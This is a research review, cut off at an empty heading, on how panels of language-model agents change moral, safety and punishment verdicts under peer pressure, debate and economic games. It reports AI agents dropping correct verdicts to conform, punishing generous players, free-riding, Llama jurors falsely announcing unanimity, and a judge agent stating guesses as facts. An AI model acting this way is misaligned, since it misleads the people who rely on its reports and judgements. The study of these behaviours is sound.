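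### Why the models leaned towards "unsafe"

When human juries set dollar awards, harsher views have an advantage, apparently because it is easier to argue for a higher sum. This can't explain the results from the safety panels, because the peers gave verdicts without arguments, so any preference the models had for accusations was a response to the verdict alone.

Safety training is one possible cause. Developers train chat models not to help with harmful requests, and a model trained this way may treat a missed harm as worse than a false alarm. It might then give more weight to an accusation than to a defence.

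The models' behaviour when tested alone fits this explanation poorly. In *Safety-Flag*, Hu (2026) tested the same six models without peers on seven benchmarks. Llama flagged 85% of harmless items, but OLMo flagged only 10% and missed 54% of the harmful ones. OLMo therefore had no general tendency to call items harmful. Yet with six silent peers, it called every item in three datasets unsafe. Since these peers made no accusation, something else in the prompt seems to have changed its answers.

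The wording of the question may explain the asymmetry. "Unsafe" was always option A, and the option began with "Yes". A model that tends to pick the first option, or to say yes, when asked again will appear to yield to accusers. Severity ratings may not be an independent check, because the models wrote them after their verdicts and may have chosen numbers to match. Swapping the two options would show how much of the asymmetry comes from the format.

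Even with the options in random order, models can yield more in one direction than the other. Mehdizadeh and Hilbert (2025), in *When Your AI Agent Succumbs to Peer-Pressure*, told agents what share of their peers disagreed with them about topics such as green energy. On questions about values, agents that had said yes held firm, while those that had said no changed easily. On questions about attitudes, the pattern reversed. Asking "Is this harmful?" and asking "Is this acceptable?" might therefore produce opposite results for the same post.

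The two adoption rates also come from different items, since a model can switch to "unsafe" only on items it had called safe. Some of the items it had called unsafe were dangerous, and it was right not to call those safe because its peers did, so part of the resistance to reassurance is good judgment. But this doesn't justify the switches in the other direction, where models abandoned correct verdicts about harmless items because six peers had called the items unsafe.

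The wording seems the most serious of these problems. Silent peers alone raised the average false-alarm rate by 20 points, so the format affects the answers, but the experiment can't show whether it affects accusations and defences equally.

### Newer models

Hu and Qu also showed the accusing messages to four OpenAI models, using up to 40 harmless items from each of three datasets. GPT-3.5-turbo switched to "unsafe" every time. Depending on the dataset, GPT-4o-mini switched on 78 to 95% of items, GPT-4.1-mini on 8 to 20%, and GPT-5.4-mini, the newest, on 12 to 58%. When the peers were silent, each model switched on fewer than 10% of items, so answering again can't explain most of these changes. Hu and Qu didn't test the opposite direction, so the results don't show whether these models give in more readily to accusations than to defences.

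In *Whitewashing Hate, Smearing Harmless Content*, a study of hate speech, Lu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested both accusation and defence by giving models false feedback that appeared to come from a reviewer. Most of the models yielded more when the feedback called a harmless post hateful than when it called a hateful post harmless. When the feedback merely disagreed with Gemini 2.5, the model's accuracy on one dataset fell from 80% to 47% for harmless posts, but only from 89% to 82% for hateful ones. GPT-5.1 usually showed the same pattern, though on one dataset some kinds of feedback produced the opposite pattern.

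Llama-3.1-8B yielded more to "harmless" in this study, although it had yielded far more to "unsafe" in the safety panels. The same model can therefore yield more readily to accusation or to defence, depending on the task and on who seems to be speaking. This makes it risky to say that any model generally yields more to accusation. Safety training is also less likely to be the whole explanation, since Llama's training was the same in both studies.

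Models often respond unequally to equal pressure outside moderation too. In *Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs*, Blandfort, Karayil and colleagues (2026) asked models including GPT-5.2, Grok 4.1 and DeepSeek V3.2 to choose between two groups of people, such as whom to save from death. They then added a short prompt in favour of one group or the other. In about 40% of the cases in which a model had shown no preference, one prompt shifted its choices significantly more than the opposite prompt did.

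These asymmetries didn't always favour condemnation. One set of questions asked models to attribute negative traits to richer or poorer people. The models usually chose the poorer ones, but a prompt could move them away from this stereotype much more easily than towards it. Between a tenth and a fifth of the significant effects on these two kinds of question went in the opposite direction to the prompt, and many of these came from GPT-5.2 answering without reasoning first. An accusation could therefore make some models more lenient, at least if it reads as an attempt to sway them.

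### From "unsafe" to "blameworthy"

Calling something unsafe differs from blaming someone. Bomb-making instructions are dangerous even if nobody has done anything wrong yet, and a man who reads his sister's diary is to blame even though a post about it endangers no one. Ethics comes closer to blame than the other datasets do, but the models still judged whether an act was acceptable, not how much the person who did it deserved to suffer for it.

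van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, studied blame directly. They gave four models 2,939 personal disputes from Reddit and added a short remark to each, such as that most people the narrator had talked to thought the narrator had overreacted. Remarks that blamed the narrator changed 11.4% of verdicts, and remarks in the narrator's favour changed 10.2%. The difference is about one percentage point, compared with 58 in the safety panels. Both effects are also small, because the models contradicted themselves in 4 to 13% of cases when they simply judged the same dispute again.

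However, some defences increased the blame on the narrator. Adding "I don't think I did anything wrong here" raised the share of verdicts that put the narrator at fault by 1.9 points. In one dispute, a man had questioned his girlfriend's decision to drink tea, because caffeine gives her severe anxiety. Three of the four models originally blamed nobody. When he ended by declaring his innocence instead of asking whether he was wrong, three models switched to blaming him. The most effective defence was to say that the other person had behaved badly before, which adds a second accusation.

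The Reddit disputes contain only the narrator's side, and a narrator who reports that others disapprove has given the model some evidence. *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?* (2026) used simulated trials to compare jurors' severity ratings before and after they read the defendant's statement. Whether the ratings rose or fell depended largely on which model played the jurors. A contributor who appeals against a ban could therefore help or hurt her case, depending on which model reviews the appeal.

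Models may also be poor at telling true accusations from false ones. Kim and Flanigan (2026), in *Right or Wrong, Models Comply*, told nine models that experts or most people favoured a particular answer to a moral question. The models switched from a wrong answer to the right one 36.8% of the time, and from a right answer to the wrong one 37.1% of the time. On factual questions, they accepted right answers more often than wrong ones, at 40.2% and 31.8%.

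This result doesn't rule out a lean towards accusation, because the researchers sorted answers by whether they were correct, not whether they condemned anyone. The models also scored only 50.3% on the moral questions on their own, no better than guessing, so they had little basis for telling good advice from bad. But if moderators are this poor at telling the difference, a false accusation will spread among them about as easily as a true one.

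### Prompts, reasons and separate votes

Hu and Qu tried to undo the peers' effect with a third prompt, but only for Qwen2.5-7B, the one model that changed its verdicts often enough in both directions to give a stable estimate. An instruction to think independently restored 44% of the changed verdicts, a prompt about accountability restored 28%, and a control prompt calling for vigilance restored 19%. The ranking of these prompts varied by dataset and direction. Qwen2.5-7B yielded almost equally to accusation and defence to begin with, so these figures don't show whether a prompt could correct a lean towards accusation.

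Instructions to stand firm can also make models less likely to accept valid corrections. Hussain and Nielbo (2026), in *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance–Receptivity Frontier*, tested six remedies for conformity on 23 open models. Using scripted peers and factual questions, they measured how often models accepted correct answers from peers and how often they rejected wrong ones. On general-knowledge questions, the strongest remedy from earlier research helped models keep 7.9 points more of their right answers, but it made them accept 15.3 points fewer corrections. Kim and Flanigan saw the same trade-off on moral questions, where an instruction to ignore outside opinion reduced good and bad changes about equally. A moderator with such an instruction would resist a false accusation, but it might also ignore a colleague who had found a real forgery.

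Reasoning before answering was the only remedy that led models both to keep more of their right answers and to accept more corrections. The gains were 7.2 and 9.6 points respectively, and they appeared only on subjects such as mathematics, where a model can work out the answer itself. In the false-citations case, an agent could open the source and see whether it supports the claim, but it can't work out how long a ban should be in the same way. Checking might therefore protect agents' judgement of the facts better than their judgement of the penalty.

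A dissenter can reduce conformity, depending on what it says. On the general-knowledge questions, models conformed 7.5 points less when one peer gave the right answer and the rest were wrong than when all the peers gave the same wrong answer. A devil's advocate that offered a different wrong answer made almost no difference. If this applies to moderation, appointing an agent to defend the accused will do little good unless it has a sound defence.

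The simplest safeguard may be to have agents vote before they read one another's opinions. In the safety panels, combining the models' solo verdicts gave a false-alarm rate of 21.6%, compared with 100% after the accusing message. Hu and Qu recommend keeping reviewers' information separate, though they haven't tested a full system that does this. Some evidence also suggests that discussion adds little to offset the risk. In *SLMJury* (2026), which had small models judge whether answers were correct, no debate did better than its strongest member alone.

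Separate votes can't remove mistakes that the judges share. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, estimated that ten model judges were equivalent to only about 3.5 independent ones. A site could try to choose judges that raise few false alarms on their own. In *AICompanionBench* (2026), which tested models on conversations with AI companions, GPT-5.4 wrongly flagged 26% of harmless cases and DeepSeek V4 Pro only 6 to 8%. But judges chosen this way may still raise false alarms in a group. OLMo had the lowest false-alarm rate of the six open models when working alone, yet it was the one that called everything unsafe once six silent reviewers appeared in its prompt.

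## How moral verdicts change when agents discuss a case

Hu and Qu invented the peers in their safety panels, so no peer could argue a case or change its verdict. When real models discuss a moral case, their verdicts often change but do not always become harsher. The direction depends on which models take part, which one speaks first and what they have to decide. In most studies of these discussions, the models judged who was to blame or whether a harmful act was acceptable. Only one study compares penalties before and after a discussion, and it covers a single case.

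### Blaming more people or different people

In *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate*, Sachdeva and van Nuenen paired up GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash to debate 1,000 disputes. They chose the disputes that had most divided commenters on the Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. The models could choose from five verdicts: the poster was to blame, the other person was, both were, neither was, or more information was needed.

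Here, a verdict that clears the narrator usually blames the other person, so it isn't necessarily lenient. The number of people a verdict blames (zero, one or two) is a better measure of harshness.

In the main version of the experiment, both models gave their verdicts at the same time, and if they disagreed, each read the other's reasons. Pairs agreed immediately on 53 to 66% of the disputes. In the rest, GPT-4.1 rarely changed its verdict. Over all 1,000 disputes, it revised 3.1% of its verdicts when paired with Claude and 0.6% when paired with Gemini, while Claude and Gemini revised 28 to 41% of theirs.

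The table lists the two most common changes that Claude and Gemini made against each opponent. The counts are estimates. They assume that the published percentages refer to debates that went past the first round, because the totals don't add up otherwise.

| Debate | Who changed | Whom it blamed, before and after | Debates | People blamed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude and GPT-4.1 | Claude | Both → other person | 90 | One fewer |
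| | Claude | Neither → other person | 52 | One more |
| Claude and Gemini | Gemini | Narrator → both | 95 | One more |
| | Gemini | Narrator → other person | 62 | Same |
| | Claude | Other person → both | 60 | One more |
| | Claude | Both → other person | 35 | One fewer |
| GPT-4.1 and Gemini | Gemini | Narrator → other person | 151 | Same |
| | Gemini | Neither → other person | 44 | One more |

Among these changes, debating GPT-4.1 led Claude to blame slightly fewer people, while debates between Claude and Gemini added blame. Debates between Gemini and GPT-4.1 mostly moved blame from one person to another. The listed changes are only a quarter to a half of the changes each model made, so the full totals could differ.

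GPT-4.1 drew both partners towards its opening verdict. In 79 to 85% of the disputes, it initially blamed only the narrator's opponent, and because it seldom changed its position, most agreements were on that verdict. This tendency favours the narrator. If it carried over to moderation, where the narrator is usually the person complaining, it would count against the accused contributor.

The debates between Claude and Gemini suggest one way for a group to become harsher than any of its members. Suppose one agent blames only the narrator and the other blames only the other person. If each accepts the other's point, they will agree that both people are to blame, although neither started with that view. Accusations can add up in this way, whereas an average of severity ratings can't exceed the highest rating. The same can happen with different accusations against one person. If one reviewer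 dislikes a contributor's sources and another dislikes her tone, they may end up endorsing both complaints. But in many of Gemini's moves from "narrator" to "both", it may have just followed Claude, which opened with "both" in 21% of the disputes. The published figures don't show how often the two models moved to "both" together.

When Claude and Gemini changed their verdicts in discussions with GPT-4.1, they often adopted its reasons too, especially appeals to personal boundaries and autonomy. These reasons may have persuaded them, or they may have accepted its verdict first and then repeated its reasons.

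Sachdeva and van Nuenen also tested the models alone. Gemini alone blamed both people in about a quarter of the disputes. In the first round of a debate, when its instructions mentioned another agent but it had not yet read anything from one, it did so in only 6 to 7%, and the average number of people it blamed fell from 1.15 per dispute to about 1.0. GPT-4.1 and Claude gave much the same spread of verdicts in both settings. A study that compared Gemini alone with Gemini after a debate would therefore have attributed its greater leniency to discussion, although much of the change came from the prompt.

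### The advantage of speaking first

In another version of the experiment, the models spoke in turn, so the second could read the first's verdict before giving its own. GPT-4.1 behaved very differently in this version. When Claude spoke first, nearly 90% of its debates with GPT-4.1 ended in agreement in the first round, compared with about 40% when GPT-4.1 spoke first. Gemini also agreed immediately about 90% of the time when it spoke second.

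Sachdeva and van Nuenen fitted a statistical model to the debates to separate two habits, inertia and conformity. Inertia is the tendency to repeat one's own last verdict. Conformity here is the tendency to choose a verdict that has already come up, and it has one value for verdicts from earlier rounds and another for verdicts from earlier in the same round. In outline, the model is

support for a verdict = agent's usual leaning + effect of the dispute + inertia + conformity × number of times the verdict has come up

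The verdict with the most support is the most likely one, though not certain. The results are odds ratios, where 1 means no effect:

| | Repeating its own last verdict | Each matching verdict in earlier rounds | Each matching verdict earlier in the same round |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 8.31 | 1.30 | 9.20 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 4.39 | 1.47 | 1.03 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 2.76 | 0.99 | 5.21 |

Suppose an agent giving its first verdict would otherwise be equally likely to choose either of two options, and one other agent has just chosen one of them. The probability that the agent makes the same choice is 90% for GPT-4.1 (9.20 divided by 10.20), 84% for Gemini and 51% for Claude.

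How much GPT-4.1 appears to conform to other agents depends on the procedure. It tends to adopt a verdict it is shown before its first answer, but to repeat its own verdict once it has given one. Someone who tested it only in simultaneous debates would conclude that other agents have little influence on it, and might then use it on a panel where reviewers comment in turn, which is where it conforms most.

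When all three models spoke in turn, they agreed on almost every dispute. When GPT-4.1 spoke first and Claude last, over 70% of the debates ended with the models blaming only the other person, but this effect disappeared when Claude spoke second. The order of speakers can change who gets the blame even when the facts and the models stay the same. Speaking in turn favours the first verdict, so a panel of moderators would become harsher if the most severe review usually came first and more lenient if the mildest did.

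When the prompt gave consensus the same importance as correctness, all three models changed their verdicts more often. GPT-4.1's rate rose most but remained lower than the other two models' rates.

### Accepting harm for the greater good

Discussion had a more consistent effect in *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One*, where Keshmirian and colleagues gave six models dilemmas about harming one person to benefit others. Each model rated how acceptable the harmful act was, from 1 to 7, either alone or in a group with one or two copies of itself. The groups were told to work towards a shared judgment and talked for six rounds. Each agent then reflected privately and gave a final rating.

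Groups rated the harmful acts as more acceptable than models did alone. The overall effect was 0.31 on the log-odds scale, so the odds of a rating above any given point were about 1.4 times as high in a group as alone. The effect was larger in personal dilemmas, where someone harms another person directly, for example by pushing one person to save five. It was 0.59 in these cases, or about 1.8 times the odds. If a model working alone rated 40% of the personal dilemmas above the middle of the scale, a group of its copies would rate about 55% above it. Ratings did not change significantly in impersonal dilemmas, such as flipping a switch that kills one person and saves several.

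All six models shifted, though GPT-4.1 did so reliably only in groups of three. Gemma 3 shifted the most. Reasoning at length before answering did not prevent the shift in QwQ and Qwen3.

Some of the shift may not come from discussion at all, because no model spent six rounds reconsidering a dilemma alone.

Human groups also become more willing to accept a sacrifice. Keshmirian and colleagues cite a study that attributes this entirely to greater sensitivity to consequences. When people decided as a group, they gave more weight to how many would benefit but cared no less about moral rules.

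The explanation for language models is less clear. Keshmirian and colleagues used a questionnaire that separates two reasons for accepting a sacrifice, which are impartiality (giving strangers the same weight as friends and family) and willingness to harm someone as a means to an end. In groups, willingness to harm rose significantly in five of the six models, while impartiality fell in five, significantly in three. Yet the paper also reports that impartiality rose when the data from all the models were pooled, which is hard to reconcile with the results for individual models. Those individual results suggest that most of the models, unlike people, became more tolerant of harm itself.

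A second questionnaire measured sensitivity to consequences, sensitivity to moral rules and a preference for doing nothing. The pooled result resembled the human one, because groups became more approving only when an action both produced the best outcome and broke no rule. Individual models differed from this pattern. GPT-4.1 groups, for example, became more willing to break a rule when doing so had the best consequences. But that result only just reached statistical significance, and some of the coefficients for other models have the opposite sign from what the paper describes, so the results for individual models are much less certain than the overall shift.

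The researchers also analysed the wording of the discussions. Emotional language and a focus on harm predict such shifts in people, but they did not explain the change in the models' ratings. The agents' arguments had many features typical of speakers who are unreceptive to other views, even while their ratings were changing. A group's ratings can evidently change a good deal without any sign of it in the tone of the conversation.

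### Is accepting a sacrifice lenient?

A group that finds it more acceptable to push one person to save five should also be less harsh on whoever does it. These groups' verdicts softened in that sense because they moved towards believing that the act was justified, whereas leniency usually means believing that someone did wrong and treating them gently anyway. The same shift wouldn't help the contributor who cites false sources, because no greater good justifies what she did.

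A penalty harms one person for the sake of others, so agents that are more willing to do this may also be more willing to ban a contributor as a warning to the rest, even if her offence was small. The same change in moral outlook could therefore make a group softer on someone who broke a rule for a good cause and harsher on someone whose punishment would be useful. Keshmirian and colleagues did not ask the models about punishment, so their results can't show whether this happens.

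Todorov, Müller and colleagues, in *The Wisdom of the LLM Crowd*, found a related shift in groups of five different models. They gave the models 1,000 dilemmas about a self-driving car whose brakes fail, so that it must hit one of two groups. The models first voted in private and, if they disagreed, debated for up to five rounds. They were unanimous in 36.4% of the dilemmas at the first vote and in 94.7% by the end.

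Debate strengthened the models' preference for saving the larger number of lives. The researchers measured this preference by how much being the larger group raised a group's probability of being spared, where 1 means the larger group was always spared. The average rose from about 0.71 in the private votes to about 0.90 after debate. The models' preference for saving people over animals rose even more. Across all features of the dilemmas, the average gap between the models' choices and those of people who had faced such dilemmas online grew from 0.209 to 0.315. Todorov and colleagues think the gap grew because the models fell back on simple rules, such as always saving humans, whereas people's preferences are more moderate.

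One of the dilemmas comes close to a question of condemnation. A car must hit either three children crossing on a red signal or three elderly people crossing lawfully. Four of the models immediately voted to hit the children, citing reasons that included accountability and the rule of law. The fifth, Qwen, voted to spare them. Its opening argument was muddled, but in the next round it argued clearly that children are less responsible for their actions. GPT-4.1-mini acknowledged this point but answered that responsibility and fairness mattered more. Qwen eventually joined the majority.

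In this debate, the plea for mercy lost to an argument about what lawbreakers deserve. But mercy started with only one vote out of five, and across the whole study, the odds of changing a vote were about 27 times as high for a model that began in the minority as for one in the majority. The result therefore isn't evidence that harsh arguments have a general advantage. The vote also isn't quite a punishment, since three people die whatever the models decide. The pedestrians' legal status carried more weight after debate than before, but Todorov and colleagues don't make clear whether their coefficient for it counts for or against the lawbreakers.

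### Juries that never reach a verdict

Agents do not always agree so readily. In *12 Angry AI Agents*, Ersoz (2026) had twelve agents play the jurors in the 1957 film *12 Angry Men*. In the film, eleven jurors first vote to convict a young man of murdering his father, and the twelfth gradually persuades them to acquit. Ersoz ran the trial 18 times, nine with GPT-4o and nine with Llama-4-Scout. The agents voted after every twelve turns, and a run ended without a verdict if three votes in a row brought no change.

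Seventeen of the 18 runs ended that way. The other, a Llama run in which Ersoz had not told the jurors how to vote at the start, ended in an acquittal. GPT-4o juries averaged about one changed vote per run whatever the instructions. Llama juries averaged two, but six when prompted to weigh all the evidence fairly and not cling to their first instinct.

In the runs with assigned votes, no jury ever convicted, even though a single dissenter faced eleven jurors who wanted to. Conformity would predict a conviction. The juries probably failed to convict because the agents were playing their parts. The instructions described the dissenter as unshakeable in his commitment to justice and his main opponent as absolutely certain that the defendant was guilty. Agents that follow such instructions will not reach agreement, and this reveals little about how they would behave without a script. It also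 makes it hard to accept Ersoz's explanation that GPT-4o's heavier training on human feedback made it rigid. The experiment compared only two models, which differ in many ways, so it can't single out one difference as the cause.

The jurors didn't become outraged either. The instructions described one as loud and aggressive and another as a bigot who goes on long tirades, and the agents' language showed traces of both. But the discussions had nothing like the film's scenes of fury, and Ersoz describes them as civil and emotionally flat. He judged this by reading the transcripts, without a measure of outrage like the classifier that Brady and colleagues built for tweets. He suggests that training on human feedback smooths the models' tone.

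Some of the Llama agents announced that the jury was unanimous when it wasn't, and a few wrote stage directions or "THE END" to finish the scene. Anyone who judged the outcome from the conversation would have recorded verdicts that the votes did not support. Studies of escalation could also record wrong verdicts if they rely on what agents say the group decided.

Models can keep their opinions through a debate even when they aren't assigned dramatic roles. In *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?* (2026), agents changed their chosen option in only 4 to 5% of turns and usually finished a debate with the option they had started with. Instructions about tone changed how much agreement the agents expressed, but few agents switched options. The study suggests giving agents different information if a debate is meant to change their opinions.

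### Early impressions and the defendant's statement

A simulated juror may also keep its verdict after hearing from the defendant. *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?* introduces JuryBench, a set of 500 invented criminal cases written to be contestable. Twenty models each played twelve jurors with different backgrounds and politics. Each juror decided a case with and without a statement in which the defendant justified the act, expressed remorse or asked for sympathy, and the jurors never discussed the case with one another. A legal expert had scored every possible charge for severity, from 0 for not guilty to 15 for the gravest crimes.

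The defendant's statement usually made no difference to the severity of the verdict. Depending on the model, 68 to 86% of verdicts were equally severe with and without it. The paper compares this to human jurors, most of whom make up their minds early in a trial. That comparison goes too far if the models made the two decisions separately, as they appear to have done, because a model that reads the whole file at once has no early impression to hold on to.

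Fifteen of the 20 models gave harsher verdicts on average when the defendant had spoken. The effects were small, ranging from 0.55 points more lenient with Gemini 3 Flash to 0.59 points harsher with Qwen3. Some jurors treated an apology as an admission, and others distrusted emotional speeches. One juror played by Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote that a charismatic appeal did not outweigh the financial evidence.

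Jurors tended to respond better to a statement when the defendant's background suited the politics in the juror's profile, and this fit mattered more than emotion or remorse. A panel with a single political outlook might therefore be systematically hard on some defendants before discussion begins.

### Prison terms before and after discussion

None of these experiments let agents choose a penalty and then discuss it, as the mock jurors did when they set damages. *Agents on the Bench* (Jiang and Yang, 2024) comes closest. Its three agents, a presiding judge, a second judge and a lay judge, each propose a prison term and then deliberate until the presiding judge finds that they agree.

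In the one case described in full, an official took 28,900 yuan in bribes and defrauded a businessman of 300,000 yuan. The agents acting as presiding judge, second judge and lay judge first proposed 60, 48 and 54 months. After two rounds, all three agreed on 54 months, which was also the median opening proposal, so the severity shift was zero. They could have chosen a longer sentence, since the law allowed up to ten years for a fraud involving a huge sum. The real court had imposed 58 months.

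The transcript contains small distortions that could have moved the sentence either way. The second judge first wrote that the defendant "may have shown some remorse" and might be a first-time offender. In the discussion, the judge stated both guesses as facts, saying that the defendant had shown genuine remorse and had no criminal record, although the case summary mentions neither. The presiding judge said the lay judge supported a heavier sentence but left out that the lay judge had also given weight to remorse. If errors like these mostly ran in one direction, they could push a group beyond its members' opening views. The reviewer who turned three false citations into "a pattern of deception" made the same kind of change.

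Jiang and Yang also tested their bench on 500 real Chinese cases. With GPT-4, the bench's sentences were closer to the courts' than a single model's were, scoring 86.3 against 81.0. However, the score treats a term a year longer than the court's the same as one a year shorter, so it doesn't show whether the agents became harsher or more lenient in most cases.

### Comparing the results

| Study | Task | Models | Measure | Direction of change |
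|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sachdeva and van Nuenen | Everyday disputes | GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash | Who is to blame | Mixed, depending on the pair |
| Keshmirian and colleagues | Harming one person to help others | Six, including GPT-4.1 and Llama 3.3 | Acceptability, 1 to 7 | More accepting of harm |
| Todorov and colleagues | Self-driving car dilemmas | Five, including Grok 4 Fast and GPT-4.1-mini | Whom to spare | Stronger preference for saving more lives |
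| Ersoz | Murder trial | GPT-4o, Llama-4-Scout | Guilty or not guilty | Almost none, with one acquittal |
| *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?* | Criminal cases, with no discussion | Twenty, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 | Severity of the verdict, 0 to 15 | Slightly harsher after the defendant's statement in 15 models |
| Jiang and Yang | Fraud and bribery case | GPT-4, GPT-3.5 or Qwen-7B | Months in prison | None |

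The differences between the tasks probably explain much of the disagreement. A model asked who is at fault can move blame from one person to another, and a juror with two options can only convict or acquit, so neither can express that an offence now seems twice as serious. Human juries became harsher most clearly when they could name any sum of money, and no study in the table gave a group of agents a similarly open-ended choice.

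All these models are older than those now in use. Their age matters most for the studies of blame and of murder trials, which used models that don't reason before answering. Sachdeva and van Nuenen warn that their findings may not carry over to models that reason first. The most recent models in the table, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, appear only in the study where jurors decided alone.

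## Whether agents punish too much

A model loses nothing by blaming someone, and in most of the moral debates the blame had no consequences for its target. A sanction takes something away from its target, and often from the punisher too. Testing the fourth premise, that harsher words become harsher sanctions, therefore requires experiments in which agents can impose losses on one another. Most of these use games that economists first designed for people. Some agents punished readily, others hardly at all, and a few mostly punished the wrong players. But nearly all of them decided alone, so the results are better evidence of models' prior tendencies than of escalation.

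### What too much punishment looks like

In a public goods game, each player decides how much to pay into a shared pot. The pot grows, and everyone gets an equal share of it whether or not they paid in. Suppose four players have 20 tokens each, and every token in the pot returns 0.4 tokens to each of them. If all four pay in everything, each earns 80 × 0.4 = 32 tokens. If one player, whom economists call a free rider, keeps all her tokens while the others pay in all of theirs, she earns 44 and they earn 24 each.

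The players then see what everyone contributed and may punish. Each punishment point costs the punisher one token and takes three from the target:

| Points the free rider receives | Each contributor earns | She earns |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24 | 44 |
| Five in total | 22 or 23 | 29 |
| Five from each contributor | 19 | −1 |

The free rider would have earned 32 by contributing, so a five-point penalty is enough to make free riding a mistake. Another ten points aren't needed to deter her, and they cost the contributors ten more tokens. By this standard, over-punishment is a penalty well beyond what deterrence requires, although some people would say she deserves more. It can happen even if no one is especially harsh, because each contributor may assign five points without knowing that the others are doing the same. If each of them leaves the punishment to the others, she goes unpunished.

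Antisocial punishment is easier to recognise. It happens when a free rider spends three tokens to take nine from a player who contributed everything, or when the other players single out the highest contributor for punishment.

A third-party punishment game adds a judge who has no stake in the dispute. If one player keeps $27 of $30 and gives the other $3, the judge can accept the split and collect $10, or pay $2 of that $10 to wipe out the $27. Because the judge can't choose a smaller penalty, over-punishment here means punishing too readily, such as wiping out the $16 of someone who proposed a nearly equal split of $16 and $14.

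### Punishing the biggest contributors

In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, Teo (2026) ran the public goods game for ten rounds with groups of four copies of Qwen 2.5, an open model that comes in several sizes, measured in billions of parameters. For each size, Teo calculated a targeting slope, which is the extra punishment an agent received for each additional token it had contributed. A positive slope means that more generous agents received more punishment.

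| Parameters (billions) | Slope, all rounds | Slope, first round | Correlation between punishment received and punishment dealt next |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.07 | 0.13 | 0.02 |
| 1.5 | 0.62 | 1.41 | 0.02 |
| 3 | −0.01 | 0.01 | −0.03 |
| 7 | 0.54 | −0.54 | −0.13 |
| 14 | 0.41 | 1.04 | 0.12 |
| 32 | −0.25 | −0.30 | 0.04 |

Three of the six models clearly punished antisocially over the whole game, while the largest model mostly punished low contributors, as one would want. Teo tested the same sanction under four names ("punishment", "deduction", "fee" and "points"). The slopes changed substantially with the name, so Teo treats the antisocial pattern as a secondary finding that needs replication by others.

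People sometimes punish contributors too, and revenge is a common explanation. Contributors punish a free rider, who punishes them back in the next round. If they retaliate in turn, penalties can keep rising long after the players stop caring who contributed. If agents were feuding in this way, the punishment they gave would show a clear positive correlation with the punishment they had received. In Teo's game, that correlation was close to zero for every model. Two of the three antisocial models also punished high contributors in the first round, before anyone had punished them.

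That counts against revenge as the cause of these agents' punishments, but it is weak evidence about what agents would do if they knew who had punished them. Punishment in the game was anonymous. The punishment prompt that Teo prints lists only the current round's contributions and no earlier penalties, so an agent could hardly have retaliated for one.

Teo concludes that the antisocial agents target the most conspicuous contributor by reflex. The 7-billion-parameter model doesn't fit that description, because it punished low contributors in the first round and high contributors over the game as a whole. Some of the smaller models may be writing larger numbers wherever the prompt shows larger numbers. The prompt lists a contribution beside each name and asks for a number of points for each player, so a model that did this would appear to punish generosity. This is a guess, but an experimenter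 could test it by listing how much each player kept instead of how much each gave.

The study can't show whether the agents punished too heavily, because Teo's program counted answers it couldn't read as zero points. It does show that the option to punish lowered the agents' contributions by between 0.25 and 2.32 tokens. Even the 32-billion-parameter model, which punished the right players, contributed slightly less. In a human experiment that Teo cites, the option to punish raised contributions in the final round from 3.0 tokens to 15.2.

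### Judging someone else's unfair split

*Simulating Prosocial Behavior and Social Contagion in LLM Agents under Institutional Interventions* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared five models with 54 people in the third-party game. Each judge saw 60 splits of $30, which varied in how unfair they were and how much punishment cost.

People punished less as the splits became fairer or punishment became more expensive. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o came closest to this pattern and had overall punishment rates similar to the human average, but they punished very unfair splits more often than people did. DeepSeek-v3 punished unfair splits at a high rate, largely regardless of the cost. LLaMA-3 also punished often, but its rate differed less between mildly and seriously unfair splits. Qwen-2.5 rarely punished anyone.

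The money DeepSeek-v3 gave up to keep punishing was only a number in a prompt, and a model that gives up $8 in this game has no less to spend afterwards. Its persistence looks excessive, but it may reveal little about an agent whose sanctions use up a real budget, such as a limited number of moderation actions per day.

These judges never saw one another's decisions, so their choices are a baseline for comparison with groups. Even if its members did not influence one another, a panel of DeepSeek-v3 judges could punish almost every unfair split, while a panel of Qwen-2.5 judges could punish almost none.

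### Rewards, free riders and wasted tokens

Agents that can choose between rewarding and punishing mostly reward. In *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025), seven agents played a public goods game for 15 rounds. Each round, every agent first joined one of two groups, only one of which allowed sanctions. Members of that group could spend a token either to give another member one token or to take away three. People who had played a similar game made 1.66 punishments for every reward. The ratio was below 1 for all nine model versions. It rounded to zero for GPT-4o and was highest, at 0.88, for o3-mini at its highest reasoning setting.

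The title refers to models that reason at length before answering. Several of them contributed little, and o1-mini gave a quarter of its tokens or less in 69% of its decisions. It chose the group with sanctions only 28% of the time, so in most rounds it could not punish anyone. Explaining one of its choices, o1-mini wrote that contributing nothing would maximize its own payoff.

The ratios alone make the agents look gentle, but the earnings suggest that some of them punished a good deal. A reward moves one token from one agent to another, so the group loses nothing. A punishment destroys four tokens, one from the punisher and three from the target. The rest of an agent's average earnings follow from the rules. Each agent starts a round with 20 tokens to contribute or keep and 20 more for sanctions, and every token paid into a pot adds 0.6 tokens to the total. Without any punishment, average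 earnings would therefore be

40 + 0.6 × average contribution

GPT-4o agents contributed 13.71 tokens on average, for which the formula gives earnings of 48.2, and they earned 48.1. At its highest reasoning setting, o3-mini's agents contributed 12.57 tokens and should have earned 47.5, but they earned only 37.0. By this calculation, punishment destroyed more than ten tokens per agent per round, or about two and a half punishments each. The agents earned less than the 40 tokens each would have had if nobody had contributed or punished.

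This is the clearest sign of over-punishment in any of these games, though it rests on a single run and the published averages don't show whom the agents punished. Heated discussion can't have caused it, because the agents could not send messages. They saw anonymous records of earlier contributions and sanctions, so they could have imitated each other. People become more willing to punish when they see their peers do it, but Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues didn't test whether agents do.

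### Making a model angry

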